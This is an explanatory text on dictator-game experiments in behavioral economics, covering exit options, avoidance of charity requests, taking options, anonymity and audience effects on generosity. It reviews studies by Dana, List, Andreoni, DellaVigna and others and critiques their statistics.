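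| Sensitivity (s) | Best choice in the game | Utility in the game | Utility from leaving | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Keep $10 | 9.5 | 9 | Stays |
| 0.5 | Keep $10 | 7.5 | 9 | Leaves |
| 0.9 | Keep $10 | 5.5 | 9 | Leaves |
| 1.5 | Give $5 | 5 | 9 | Leaves |

The formula explains why even someone who gives nothing might pay a dollar to leave. A dictator with a sensitivity of 0.5 won't spend $5 to satisfy the recipient, but she will spend $1 to leave without disappointing anyone. It also explains why almost nobody left the private game, where the recipient expected nothing.

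But the formula predicts far too many exits. Every dictator who gives $5 out of concern for the recipient's expectations should leave, because leaving gives her $9 instead of $5, however sensitive she is to those expectations. In fact, 26 of the 43 dictators who planned to give stayed. The formula also predicts no gifts in the private game, where any gift would cost the dictator money and exceed the recipient's expectations, yet more than half of the dictators in that game planned one. Dana and colleagues do not doubt that some people care about others' welfare, and they offer the formula only as a first step.

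An obvious repair is to give each dictator a β as well as a sensitivity to expectations, and to apply that sensitivity only to gifts that fall short of what the recipient expects. An equal split is still worth 5 to the dictator, and leaving is worth 9(1 − β), so a dictator who would split equally leaves only if her β is below about 0.44. Suppose two dictators both have a sensitivity of 0.6, but one has a β of 0.3 and the other a β of 0.5. Both give $5 in the standard game. When they are offered $9 to leave, leaving is worth 6.3 to the first and 4.5 to the second, so only the first leaves.

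This version can account for both the givers who left and those who stayed, but it is harder to refute because, besides the two parameters, it needs a value for what each dictator thought the recipient expected. The experimenters did not measure those beliefs, which probably varied. In interviews afterward, some participants said that people ought to keep all $10 and that others expected them to. For these participants e would be zero, so they would have had no reason to leave, whatever their sensitivity.

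### How much is an exit worth?

Outside the laboratory, people often choose which situations to enter, which economists call sorting. *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences* (Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, 2012) added this choice to dictator games. As Capraro and colleagues describe it, dictators could skip the game and take the most it could have paid them. A selfish dictator then gets the same money either way, so the useful measure is how many people still share, not how many leave. Van der Weele and colleagues, who mention a small fee for leaving, report that 61 percent of dictators shared in the standard game and 23 percent when they could opt out.

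If the two groups were otherwise alike, about six in ten of the people who would have shared did not share when they could leave. That is more than the 40 percent of givers who left in Dana and colleagues' studies, which is unsurprising if leaving cost less.

Lazear, Malmendier and Weber also tried a version in which the future recipient first decided whether to share $2 with the future dictator. Dictators seemed less likely to leave when the recipient had shared, but van der Weele and colleagues note that the difference was not statistically significant.

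A single offer of $9 shows only whether a person's price for leaving is above or below $9. In *Is generosity involuntary?*, Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2007) estimated the prices themselves. They used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, according to *Do people avoid opportunities to donate?* (Knutsson, Martinsson and Wollbrant, 2012). In its usual form, each person names the lowest payment she would accept for leaving, and a random draw then sets the payment on offer. If the draw is at least as high as her price, she leaves with the drawn amount. Otherwise she plays. The price she names affects whether she leaves but not how much she is paid for leaving, so she has no reason to misstate her price.

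If people care only about outcomes, this price should be at least the full endowment. A selfish person should demand the full endowment because she can get that much by playing and giving nothing. A giver should demand at least as much because her choice shows that she prefers her division to keeping everything. But the mean price was 82 percent of the endowment, and only 36 percent of subjects named prices consistent with selfish or social preferences.

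The other 64 percent were willing to give up money to leave. That is about twice the share who left for $9, partly because even a price slightly below the full endowment counts. The procedure also takes some thought, and some of these people may have misunderstood it. For instance, a selfish subject who treated it like haggling could have named the wrong price without caring about the recipient. The mean is therefore a less certain measure of how much people dislike the dictator game than it appears, although it is consistent with the result of the simpler $9 offer.

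### Avoiding requests outside the laboratory

Psychologists had seen similar behavior decades earlier. Dana and colleagues recount a 1973 experiment by Gaertner, in which a Black caller told white Americans that he had dialed their number by mistake with his last dime and needed someone to phone for a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if he got to ask, but also more likely to hang up before he could. Someone who cared only about getting him a tow truck would have wanted to hear what he needed.

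DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) ran a much larger test in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*. Between April and October 2008, their solicitors visited 7,668 households in towns around Chicago to raise money for a local children's hospital or an out-of-state hurricane research center. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before that gave a one-hour window for the visit. A third group got a flyer with a box to check if they did not want to be disturbed.

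People who enjoy giving should make a point of being home, or send a check if they can't be. People who give only because refusing is unpleasant should stay away from the door. The unadjusted results were:

| Treatment | Households | Opened the door | Gave to the hospital | Gave to the research center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flyer | 3,166 | 40.9% | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Flyer | 3,432 | 37.5% | 6.5% | 4.6% |
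| Flyer with opt-out box | 1,070 | 33.6% | 7.9% | 2.9% |

Fewer people came to the door when they knew who was coming. Among households visited by the same solicitor on the same day, the opt-out box reduced giving by 28 percent for the hospital and about 40 percent for the research center. This reduction is statistically significant at the 5 percent level for the two charities together but not for either one alone, so the evidence is stronger for the door-opening result. Without the same-day, same-solicitor comparison, the box seems to have raised giving to the hospital, but the researchers didn't run every treatment on every date, and donation rates changed over the months.

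Nearly all of the lost donations were $10 or less, an amount people might give to end an awkward conversation. The plain flyer, by contrast, barely changed giving. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that it drew some willing givers to the door while reluctant ones stayed away.

To put a price on the awkwardness, they offered other households between nothing and $10 to answer a short survey, which showed how strongly money affects whether people come to the door. Combining the experiments, they estimated that refusing a solicitor in person feels as bad as losing $3.75 when the charity is the hospital and $1.44 when it is the research center. They also estimated that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit. These estimates assume that the discomfort of refusing shrinks steadily as the gift grows, so they are less direct evidence than people not answering the door.

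People may not answer the door simply because they are busy or wary of strangers. DellaVigna and colleagues reply that anyone who wanted to help but disliked the visit could have given another way. The figures in the table imply that about 455 households gave at the door, while one gave by mail or online. Their reply would be more convincing for large gifts than for small ones, because finding an envelope and a stamp is a lot of trouble for someone who wants to give $5.

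Knutsson and colleagues found evidence that people may avoid an opportunity to give even when no solicitor is present. Swedish shoppers pay a deposit on cans and bottles and get it back from machines in grocery stores. From 2006, one large chain gradually installed machines with an extra button that sent the refund to charity. The study compared each month with the same month a year earlier in more than 180 stores. Recycling fell significantly in the month when a store got the new machine, and fell further afterward. Some customers may have taken their bottles elsewhere to avoid the choice. But stores replaced machines when the old ones broke or wore out, so some customers may have left because of the breakdowns and not come back. Recycling did not decline significantly in the months before the replacement, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

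### What are people avoiding?

In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) varied how directly Salvation Army bell ringers asked shoppers for donations. Over four days in December 2009, the ringers stood at one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston. In some periods they kept silent and avoided eye contact. In others they looked at each shopper, wished them a merry Christmas and said "Please give today." Shoppers could see both doors from the parking lot, and switching doors meant walking about 70 feet out of their way.

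Few people avoided a silent ringer, and even fewer sought one out. When ringers stood at both doors instead of one, the number of givers nearly doubled, so most givers would donate if they passed a kettle but would not walk to the other door to do so. The spoken request raised giving by 45 to 69 percent, but it also drove away nearly a third of the shoppers who would otherwise have used that door. An earlier version of the paper, *Avoiding The Ask*, put the share between 26.2 and 32.6 percent.

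Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge flaws in their design. They overlooked a side door, near the recycling area, that many shoppers used. They counted 17,622 passages through the doors but had only 16 blocks of time to compare. They also collected no data without a solicitor at first, so they returned later to count shoppers on four ordinary days.

*Fair weather avoidance* (Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues, 2015) reports a replication in Anchorage, Alaska, that deliberately changed many details of the Boston study. Young men, instead of young women, stood at one of two doors and sold $1 pins for a little-known kidney charity. On three days of normal November weather, the share of customers entering by that door fell from 51.2 percent without a solicitor to 46.2 percent with one. After adjustment for date and time, the door's traffic fell 8.9 percent, far less than in Boston. Trachtman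 and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the side door in Boston, which offered an easier escape and accounted for most of the avoidance there.

On the fourth day, the temperature was about 0°F and the avoidance disappeared. People may dislike being asked, but not enough to walk farther in that cold. But solicitation lasted only one hour that day, so something else about the day could have been responsible.

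The two supermarket experiments show that people avoid requests, but not why. Dana and colleagues describe givers who took the exit as "insincere", since they abandoned their gifts when the recipient wouldn't know. Andreoni and colleagues think that people who avoid a request may be quite generous. On their account, a request arouses empathy, and people stay away because they know they will find it hard to refuse. They argue that concern for one's image can't explain the effect of a spoken request, because a shopper can look just as generous by giving to a bell ringer who says nothing. But refusing someone who has made eye contact and asked probably looks worse than walking past a bell, so image may still play a part. Andreoni and colleagues accept that DellaVigna and colleagues' model of social pressure could also produce their results.

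The empathy and social-pressure accounts both predict that a purely selfish person gains nothing from a detour. Exits from the dictator game tentatively support this prediction. Forty percent of the dictators who had planned to give paid to leave, compared with 17 percent of those who had planned to keep everything. The second group had only 18 people, however, so the difference could be chance.

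## What happens to giving when people may also take?

Unlike an option to leave the game, a taking option still makes the dictator decide how much to share, but it also lets her take money from the recipient. If she prefers giving away $2 to keeping everything, the chance to take $1 shouldn't change that preference. List tested this in 2005 with students at the University of Maryland.

Each player started with $5, and each dictator received another $5. In the baseline, dictators could give the recipient any of the extra money, in 50-cent steps, and a gift of $2.50 left both players with the same amount. A second group of dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, and a third could take up to $5, which was all the recipient had. In the last treatment, dictators could also take up to $5, but everyone had first spent 30 minutes sorting mail for a charity, which earned dictators $10 and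 recipients $5.

| Treatment | Dictators | Gave something | Mean transfer | Recipient's mean final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | $6.33 |
| May take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | $5.33 |
| May take $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | $2.52 |
| May take $5, after earning the money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | $4.00 |

A single extra option cut the share of givers in half. When dictators could take as much as they could give, almost nobody gave.

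Many dictators still avoided the most selfish choice. When they could take $5 of unearned money, the median dictator took $4.50, so at most half of them took everything. When both players had earned their money, 31 of the 47 dictators neither gave nor took, and only 13 took anything. That treatment had the fewest givers, yet its recipients ended up with $1.48 more on average than those whose dictators could take $5 of unearned money. So the share of givers is a poor measure of generosity once people can also take.

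List concluded that people do have social preferences, but not the kind that the usual models describe. In a 2005 working paper, *Altruism or Artefact?*, Bardsley had already reported a similar result, that a taking option could reverse people's generosity, and had drawn the harsher conclusion that giving in dictator games may be a product of the experiment itself. If the only thing a student can do with the experimenter's money is give some away, she may reasonably infer that the experiment is about giving and that she ought to give. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics, and letting her take money as well removes this one.

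Bardsley also considered whether people may judge an option partly by the other options available to them. In the published version, *Dictator game giving* (2008), he thought the data favored the first explanation. List noted that students around the world have given cash to anonymous strangers in laboratories but that people rarely do so anywhere else, which fits that explanation.

### Does less giving rule out a fixed preference?

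The inequity-aversion model predicts that people who would have given in the baseline will still give when they can also take. List wrote that if inequity aversion explains the baseline gifts, changing the choice set should have no influence. That is too strong, because a selfish dictator who gave nothing in the baseline will take $1 when she can.

Even this prediction depends on the assumption that preferences have a single peak. This means that a person has a favorite division of the money and likes other divisions less the further they are from it in either direction. Preferences that follow the Fehr–Schmidt formula have a single peak, and in the formula a dollar not taken counts exactly the same as a dollar given. The table compares two dictators who follow the formula with a third, invented one whose preference has two peaks.

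| Choice | Final payoffs | Utility if β = 0.25 | Utility if β = 0.6 | Utility with two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take $1 | $11 and $4 | 9.25 | 6.8 | 8 |
| Do nothing | $10 and $5 | 8.75 | 7 | 6 |
| Give $2.50 | $7.50 and $7.50 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7 |

The dictator with a β of 0.25 does nothing in the baseline and takes the dollar when she can. The one with a β of 0.6 gives $2.50 in both games. The two-peaked dictator wants either a fair result or as much money as possible, and dislikes anything in between. She gives $2.50 in the baseline but takes $1 when she can, even though her preference is fixed and depends only on the final payoffs. Enough people like her could produce a large drop in giving. Such a population would be strange, but we can't rule it out from the drop in giving alone.

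A stricter test works for preferences of any shape. If preferences are fixed, adding an option cannot raise the share of people who choose an old one. A dictator who does nothing when she could take $1 must like doing nothing at least as much as giving any amount, so (ties aside) she would have done nothing in the baseline too. Anyone who stops giving when taking is allowed must therefore take instead.

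List's figures imply that some did not. The 16 people who gave when they could also take $1 gave an average of 31 percent of the extra $5, or about $25 in total. But the mean transfer across all 46 dictators was $0.33, or only about $15 in total, so about 10 dictators must have taken $1. That leaves 20 who transferred nothing, or 43 percent, compared with 7 of 24, or 29 percent, in the baseline.

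The mean is somewhat uncertain. *Dictator giving and taking* (Drouvelis, 2023) reports it as $0.09, which would imply that about 21 dictators took the dollar and only about 20 percent did nothing. But List writes that nearly twice as many dictators took $5 when they could as took $1 when that was the limit. No more than 25 took $5, so probably at most around 13 took $1, which fits the higher mean better.

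Even if 43 percent is right, samples of 24 and 46 are too small to show whether the difference is real. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 30 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test).

Drouvelis's own experiment provides better evidence. He repeated List's three unearned-money treatments with 165 dictators at the University of Botswana, where he could use the same instructions because English is an official language. Each player started with 10 pula, and the dictator had another 10 to share. In the baseline, 92 percent of dictators gave something. When they could also take 1 pula, only 64 percent gave, and the share who neither gave nor took rose by nearly 20 points from about 8 percent.

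About 4 of 53 dictators did nothing in the baseline, compared with about 14 of 53 when they could take 1 pula. Fifteen fewer people gave, but only about five took the pula. Chance alone would produce a rise or fall this large in the number doing nothing about 2 percent of the time, so this is reasonably good evidence against fixed outcome-based preferences of any shape.

But the pattern doesn't appear everywhere. When Drouvelis let dictators take up to 10 pula, 64 percent again gave, and only 8 percent did nothing, about the same as in the baseline. *Dictator giving when recipients can opt out* (Abraham and Krčál, 2026) reports a Czech comparison in which 36 percent of dictators gave nothing when they could only give. When other dictators could also take, 42 percent gave and 32 percent took the maximum. The remaining 26 percent either did nothing or took less than the maximum, so the share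 doing nothing didn't rise.

Doing nothing seems to become more common only when the sole taking option is a small amount. Perhaps a dictator who could have taken a dollar feels that keeping just her own money is the moderate choice. When she can also take larger amounts, she can take a little and still feel moderate. This explanation is speculation based on a handful of treatments, and the strongest evidence for the effect is a single comparison of 106 students.

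### Does a taking option change whose money it is?

A dictator might also read the choice set as information about ownership. Neither player earned the money, so she may not know whether the extra $5 is hers. If she can only give, she may assume that both players have a claim to it. If she can also take the recipient's money, she may conclude that all of it is hers. Her idea of fairness would then be the same in both games, and only her beliefs about who is entitled to the money would differ.

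*Give and Take in Dictator Games* (Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2012) tested this explanation online with Danish adults aged 21 to 84. Each pair had 300 kroner (about $50), provisionally split into 200 for the dictator and 100 for the recipient. Every dictator could give up to 100 kroner, and some could also take up to 100. In half of the groups the money was a windfall. In the other half each person first earned 150 kroner by counting orange squares in a grid, so both had an equal claim to the total. List's mail sorters, by contrast, had received unequal pay for the same work.

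With windfall money, 74 percent of dictators gave when they could only give, and 34 percent gave when they could also take. With earned money, the figures were 71 and 36 percent. Knowing that the recipient had earned half the total made little difference, even though a dictator who transferred nothing kept 50 kroner the recipient had worked for.

Cappelen and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about ownership can't explain the effect. They are probably right about most of the effect, but they estimated that earning the money shrank the drop in giving by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 9, so they can't rule out a reduction of about 20 points out of 40.

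Their experiment is also relevant to Bardsley's idea that giving is an artefact. Participants made their choices at home, and a government statistics agency kept the key to their identities, so the researchers could not tell who had chosen what. The effect therefore does not require a visible experimenter. But participants could still have guessed the study's purpose from the list of options on the screen. The drop in giving was about as large for women as for men, and did not differ significantly by age or education.

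Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, found that taking options substantially reduce giving across the literature as a whole. A large meta-analysis by Engel in 2011 had found no significant effect. Zhang and Ortmann repeated it and confirmed most of its results, but they disagreed with how it had coded the taking option.

The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well established, but its size is uncertain. When dictators could take everything the recipient started with, 10 percent of them gave in Maryland, 34 percent in Denmark and 64 percent in Botswana. Drouvelis suggests that *botho*, a concept that governs social relations in Botswana, may explain the generosity there, though he did not test this.

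Some people give regardless of what they learn about others' behavior. O'Garra, Capraro and Kujal (2019), in *The Effect of Social Information in the Dictator Game*, gave dictators on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1.50 and recipients 50 cents. Dictators could take the recipient's 50 cents, give 50 cents or do neither. Each dictator said what she would do if an earlier dictator had given, taken or done neither. About 80 percent made the same choice in all three cases, and about 30 percent always gave.

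People who always gave tended to see being moral as central to who they were. Those who adjusted their choice to the earlier dictator's cared more about looking moral to others. However, all of these dictators could also take, so the study can't show how many others would have joined the steady givers in a game without that option.

### What if the recipient chooses to play?

Abraham and Krčál suspected that giving depends so much on the available options because the dictator game is unlike anything in ordinary life. Nobody gets a windfall with instructions to consider sharing it, so players look for clues about how to behave. The researchers tried to make the game more like a request for help by letting the recipient decide whether to enter it.

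The experiment involved 288 students in Brno, Czech Republic, in 2021 and 2022. Recipients started with €5 and dictators with €15. If a recipient stayed out, both kept what they had. If she entered, the dictator could give her up to €8 and, in half the groups, could instead take up to €3. For comparison, other pairs played games in which a random device decided whether the recipient entered. Every dictator chose what to do if the recipient entered, before learning whether she had.

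| Who decided whether the recipient entered | Gave, if they could only give | Gave, if they could also take | Mean transfer, if they could only give | Mean transfer, if they could also take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random device | 64% | 42% | €1.27 | −€0.24 |
| Recipient | 50% | 43% | €1.67 | −€0.32 |

When recipients entered the game at random, the option to take cut the share of givers by 22 percentage points. When recipients had chosen to play, it cut the share by 7 points, which was not statistically significant. Abraham and Krčál conclude that the opt-in game may be a less sensitive measure of how much people care about others. If so, researchers could recover a stable preference by using a more natural game.

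The data give this hope little support. Each of the four groups had 33 to 38 dictators, and the difference between the two drops was 15 points with a standard error of 16. Even the drop with random entry is uncertain, because the reported p-value of 0.057 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.10.

When dictators could take, about the same share gave whether or not recipients had chosen to enter (42 and 43 percent in the two games). The drops in giving differed because, in the games without taking, fewer dictators gave to recipients who had chosen to enter. Those dictators may have seen entering as asking for money at no risk, and some people don't like being asked.

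The amounts transferred are also evidence against a stable preference. The taking option lowered the mean transfer by about €2 when recipients had chosen to play, compared with €1.50 under random entry. An agent would predict how much its partner would hand over no better from the opt-in game than from the standard game.

One result in the experiment is more favorable to Abraham and Krčál's idea. Dictators reported what they thought the recipient expected. With random entry, the taking option lowered the average answer from about €1 to −€0.69, so the average dictator thought the recipient expected to lose money. When recipients had chosen to enter, the average fell from €1.77 to €0.96, a change that was not significant. Dictators may have reasoned that nobody would volunteer for a game in which she expected to lose, but they still took from these recipients.

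### Is not taking the same as giving?

Korenok, Millner and Razzolini proposed an explanation of List's result that is consistent with people having orderly preferences. They started from impure altruism, the theory that people care about what the recipient ends up with and also enjoy the act of giving (the "warm glow"). Millner told VCU News (2014) that the result need not violate basic economics if dictators think of leaving money they could have taken as giving a gift.

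Suppose that a dictator has $10, the recipient has $5, and the dictator cares only about feeling that she has given $2. If she can only give, the least she can leave the recipient is $5, so she leaves $7. If she can take everything, the least she can leave is nothing, so she can take $3, leave the recipient $2, and feel just as generous. A dictator who also cares about the recipient's final payoff would take less, but the option to take would still make the recipient poorer.

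This explanation departs from outcome-based preferences because the dictator's satisfaction depends on what she could have done. An observer who knew her options and the strength of her warm glow could still predict her behavior.

The explanation works only if not taking feels the same as giving. Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2014), in *Taking, giving, and impure altruism in dictator games*, tested this with games that allowed the same final payoffs but required different amounts of taking to reach them. In one example, a dictator takes $3 of the recipient's $5 and ends up with $13 to the recipient's $2. In a parallel game with different starting amounts, she could reach the same division by giving. If not taking were equivalent to giving, the starting amounts would not matter.

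Recipients tended to earn more when the dictator had to take more to reach a given result. Taking apparently feels worse than giving feels good, so Korenok and colleagues rejected their own explanation and agreed with List that existing models could not explain the data.

List added new options, whereas Korenok and colleagues kept the final payoffs the same and changed only whether the dictator reached them by giving or taking. Other researchers do this with a "taking game", in which the recipient starts with all the money and the dictator decides how much of it to take. A dictator who takes $8 of the recipient's $10 produces the same result as one who starts with $10 and gives $2.

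People are somewhat more generous when the choice is presented as taking, but less generous when a giving game adds the option to take. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, pooled 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions and found that dictators left recipients 35.5 percent of the money in taking games, compared with 27.5 percent in ordinary giving games. Both effects fit the idea that taking seems worse than failing to give, which is also how people rate the two acts when researchers ask. In a taking game, every selfish choice means taking, so people hold back. In a giving game with a taking option, a dictator who gives nothing can feel that she has at least not taken anything.

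The 8-point difference is much smaller than List's, but it is stronger evidence in one respect. Both games offer the same final payoffs, so a person with any fixed outcome-based preference, whether it has one peak or several, should choose the same division in both. Flage also describes a later experiment by Korenok and colleagues in which most dictators preferred a giving game to a taking game with the same possible payoffs, and would give up a substantial part of their money to avoid taking. Like the dictators who accepted $9 to leave, they paid to avoid a situation in which they could have had a better outcome.

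Individual experiments often miss the effect. Of the articles Flage reviewed, 16 found no significant difference between giving and taking games, 14 found more generosity in taking games, and 3 found less. At the average effect size Flage estimates, an experiment needs roughly 230 dictators in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Most laboratory studies are far smaller.

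*Gender differences in the giving and taking variants of the dictator game* (Chowdhury, Jeon and Saha, 2017) compared a giving game with a taking game. In each game, a separate group of 70 dictators divided £10. The instructions used the neutral word "transfer" in both games, so the groups differed only in who had access to the money at the start. Recipients got an average of £2.07 in the giving game and £2.13 in the taking game.

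The overall averages were nearly equal because men and women reacted in opposite ways to the option of taking. Men left the recipient £2.12 in the giving game but £1.00 in the taking game, while women left £2.01 and £3.26. Each of these averages comes from only 35 people, so the split needs replication, but it is a reason not to treat an unchanged average as evidence that individuals have not changed.

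## Are people fairer when someone is watching?

Adding an exit or a taking option changes what a dictator can do. Experiments on audience effects usually keep her options and their payoffs the same, and change only who can find out what she chose. If she cares only about outcomes, this should not affect her choice.

### Hiding the choice from the experimenter

In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1991), Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues suspected that some dictators gave because the experimenter could see their choices. In earlier "anonymous" games, the players did not know each other's identities, but the experimenter knew who had given what. A student might give to avoid looking greedy to a professor, or in the hope of being invited to future paid experiments.

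The double-blind design hid choices from the experimenter too. In each session, 15 students sat in one room and 14 in another. One of the 15 acted as monitor and handed each of the others an unmarked envelope. Twelve envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two held 20 blank slips. Each student opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box at the back of the room and removed ten pieces of paper, in any mix of bills and slips, so all the returned envelopes were equally thick. Each recipient in the other room then picked an envelope, and the monitor recorded its contents without a name.

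Two-thirds of the 36 dictators left nothing, and 84 percent left either nothing or $1. Only two split the money equally, and one left $9. When the experimenter can see what they give, usually between a fifth and about a third of dictators give nothing. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that giving comes mainly from people's expectations about others rather than a private preference for equity.

Besides hiding dictators' choices from the experimenter, the double-blind procedure gave them an excuse toward the recipient, because two of the envelopes never held any money. In an average session, eight dictators who had money left nothing, so about ten recipients opened an envelope full of blank paper. Offers were also low without this anonymity when other students earned the role of dictator by doing well on a quiz and played a version that looked like a sale. Their offers were not significantly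 higher than those in the double-blind game (p = 0.09).

Hoffman, McCabe and Smith later removed the anonymity protections one step at a time. EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games*, an online summary of that 1996 experiment, describes four versions. The first closely followed the original procedure. The second dropped the paid monitor and the envelopes without money. In the third, the experimenters opened each envelope at their desk and recorded who had given what. In the fourth, dictators wrote their decision on a form and collected their money directly from the experimenter. Offers rose as the protections were removed, but most differences between individual versions were not statistically significant. The experiment is evidence that anonymity lowers offers overall, but it does not show which protection mattered.

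Later evidence suggests that the effect is real but smaller than the first experiment implied. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, pooled 134 studies of how observation affects generosity, cooperation and other helpful behavior. In the 12 studies where only an experimenter was watching, the average correlation between observation and helpful behavior was 0.20 (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.31). In an experiment with two equal groups, that could mean that 60 percent of observed people and 40 percent of unobserved people make the generous choice, a difference of 20 percentage points. In the original double-blind game, the share of dictators who gave nothing was more than 30 points above the usual figure.

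How much people give anonymously depends on the other conditions of the game. Buchanan (2017), in *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera*, cites an experiment in which 97 percent of dictators kept everything, but those dictators had also earned their money and were playing for high stakes. In Larson and Capra's double-blind experiment, most dictators chose the fair option when they could see all the payoffs.

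### What counts as being watched?

Hoffman, McCabe and Smith explained their results by social distance. They argued that people bring habits from everyday life, where favors are often returned, into the laboratory, and that a less isolated setting brings out those habits. Bohnet and Frey (1999) challenged this explanation in a comment, also titled *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games*, and noted that the recipient in a dictator game cannot reward or punish the dictator.

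In their own experiment, a third of dictators kept everything in the ordinary game, but none did when dictator and recipient could identify each other. All of their subjects were students in the same course, though, so a dictator might well have met her recipient again the following week. Her recipient knew who she was, knew what she had done and might later treat her differently because of it. Researchers often call all of these "being watched", along with a fourth condition in which nobody is watching at all:

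| Condition | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Someone can connect the choice with a particular person | The experimenter records who gave what |
| Informed recipient | The recipient knows that the dictator had a choice and can tell what she chose | A standard dictator game |
| Future consequences | Someone can later reward, punish or avoid the dictator because of her choice | A game that the same people play repeatedly |
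| Mere cues | Something suggests an observer, but nobody learns anything | A picture of eyes on a screen |

A dictator can face any one of these conditions without the others. In the standard game, the recipient is informed but can't identify the dictator. In the private game that Dana and colleagues ran alongside their exit experiment, the experimenters knew what each dictator had done, but the recipient didn't know there was a dictator. An AI system that records people's choices could create any of the first three conditions, depending on who can see the records and act on them.

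### When chance can take the blame

In the standard dictator game, many dictators give exactly half, but few give slightly less. *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009) begins with this puzzle. A recipient who gets nothing in the standard game knows that the dictator is responsible. Andreoni and Bernheim changed this by sometimes letting chance set the transfer.

Neither version of the Fehr–Schmidt formula explains this well. The linear version allows equal splits but not the smaller gifts that many people make. The version with a squared penalty allows smaller gifts, but its penalty for the last few cents of a lead is too small to make anyone give exactly half. Even with a penalty of 0.5 times the square of the lead, a dictator gives only $4.75 out of $10.

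Andreoni and Bernheim assumed that people care about fairness to different degrees and also want others to think they are fair. Their utility function is

U = F(1 − x, m) + t · G(x − ½)

Here x is the share of the money that the dictator gives away, and 1 − x is the share she keeps. Her concern for fairness is t, which only she knows. Her social image is m, the audience's estimate of t based on her gift. F rises with both the money she keeps and her image. G is highest at an equal split and falls faster and faster as the split moves away from it.

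A larger gift, up to half of the money, is a believable sign of fairness. Giving more costs a fair-minded dictator and a selfish one the same amount, but the fair-minded one gets more satisfaction from the smaller gap between the two shares. She is therefore willing to give more than she otherwise would to set herself apart from people who care less about fairness.

Giving more than half makes the split less equal. This bothers fair-minded dictators the most, so it is not a good way for them to prove their fairness. The most fair-minded dictators all give exactly half, and the audience judges them as a group.

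The model also explains why few people give slightly less than half. Suppose a dictator who would otherwise give $4.75 considers adding a quarter. This would cost her 25 cents, but she values the more equal result at 12.5 cents. She will add the quarter if the better image she gets from joining the people who split equally is worth more to her than the remaining 12.5 cents.

Suppose that chance sometimes imposes a low transfer, and the recipient can't tell whether chance or the dictator was responsible. A dictator who cares little about fairness can give exactly that amount and avoid some of the blame. If she gave any other low amount, the recipient would know she had chosen it. The model therefore predicts a second cluster of gifts at the imposed amount.

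The more often chance intervenes, the more easily a dictator can hide behind it. Suppose chance imposes the low amount in half of its interventions, and 30 percent of dictators choose that amount when the decision is theirs. If chance intervenes a quarter of the time, a recipient who gets the low amount should put the probability that chance was responsible at 36 percent. That probability rises to 63 percent if chance intervenes half of the time, and to 83 percent at three-quarters of the time.

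The model predicts that more dictators will use the excuse as it improves. Fairer dictators then have fewer imitators to distinguish themselves from, so they can also give less. As a result, more dictators should give the low amount and fewer should give half.

Andreoni and Bernheim tested these predictions on 59 pairs of students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each pair had $20 to divide. To make social image matter, they told the students that everyone in the laboratory would see each dictator and the amount her partner received. Nobody could see whether chance had intervened. Each dictator decided how to divide the money when chance intervened 0, 25, 50 and 75 percent of the time.

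The low transfer was $0 for 30 dictators and $1 for the other 29. Chance was equally likely to give the low amount to the partner or to the dictator. The researchers added this symmetry because dictators in a pilot study had tried to compensate their partners when chance favored the dictator.

When the low transfer was $1, the dictators' own choices were:

| Amount given | Chance never intervened | Chance intervened 75% of the time |
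|---|---|---|
| $10 | 69% | 34% |
| $1 | 3% | 48% |
| $0 | 17% | 10% |

The number of equal splits fell by half, and a large new cluster formed at $1. When the low transfer was $0 instead, in the game without chance, 57 percent of dictators gave half and 30 percent gave nothing. As chance intervened more often, fewer gave half and more gave nothing. No dictator in this group gave $1. Across both groups, most of the change came as the probability of chance intervening rose from 0 to 50 percent, and the further rise to 75 percent made no significant difference.

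A fixed preference over outcomes can't explain these changes. Each dictator knew before choosing that her decision would count, so giving $1 led to the same payoffs in both columns of the table. Pure selfishness can't explain the cluster at $1 either, because a dictator who cared only about money would have kept that dollar too. The 10 percent who gave nothing, even when they would have had an excuse for giving only $1, may have been purely selfish.

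The dictators also knew that the choice was their own, so chance could hide their responsibility only from others. This makes the experiment better evidence for social image than Larson and Capra's double-blind game, where self-image was the more likely motive. But because each dictator faced all four probabilities, some may have guessed what the researchers expected to find. Seven of the 59 changed their gifts in ways that clearly contradicted the theory.

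Social image does not explain all of the giving. A third of the dictators in the $1 group still split equally when they could have blamed chance for giving less. Many dictators in Dana and colleagues' private game also planned to give. The model assumes some real concern for fairness, since otherwise there would be no fair people to imitate.

Being identified probably mattered too. When chance played no part in the outcome, about 63 percent of the dictators in Andreoni and Bernheim's experiment gave half, compared with the 20 to 30 percent that Andreoni and Bernheim cite as typical. The stakes and the students also differed from those in other studies, so this comparison is only suggestive.

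In Wang and Camerer's *Allocators are more prosocial when affected agents can visually eavesdrop* (2024), dictators had to click on hidden payoffs to see them, much as in the experiments on willful ignorance. In one treatment, a recipient could watch the clicks through screen sharing but did not learn the dictator's choice until the end of the experiment.

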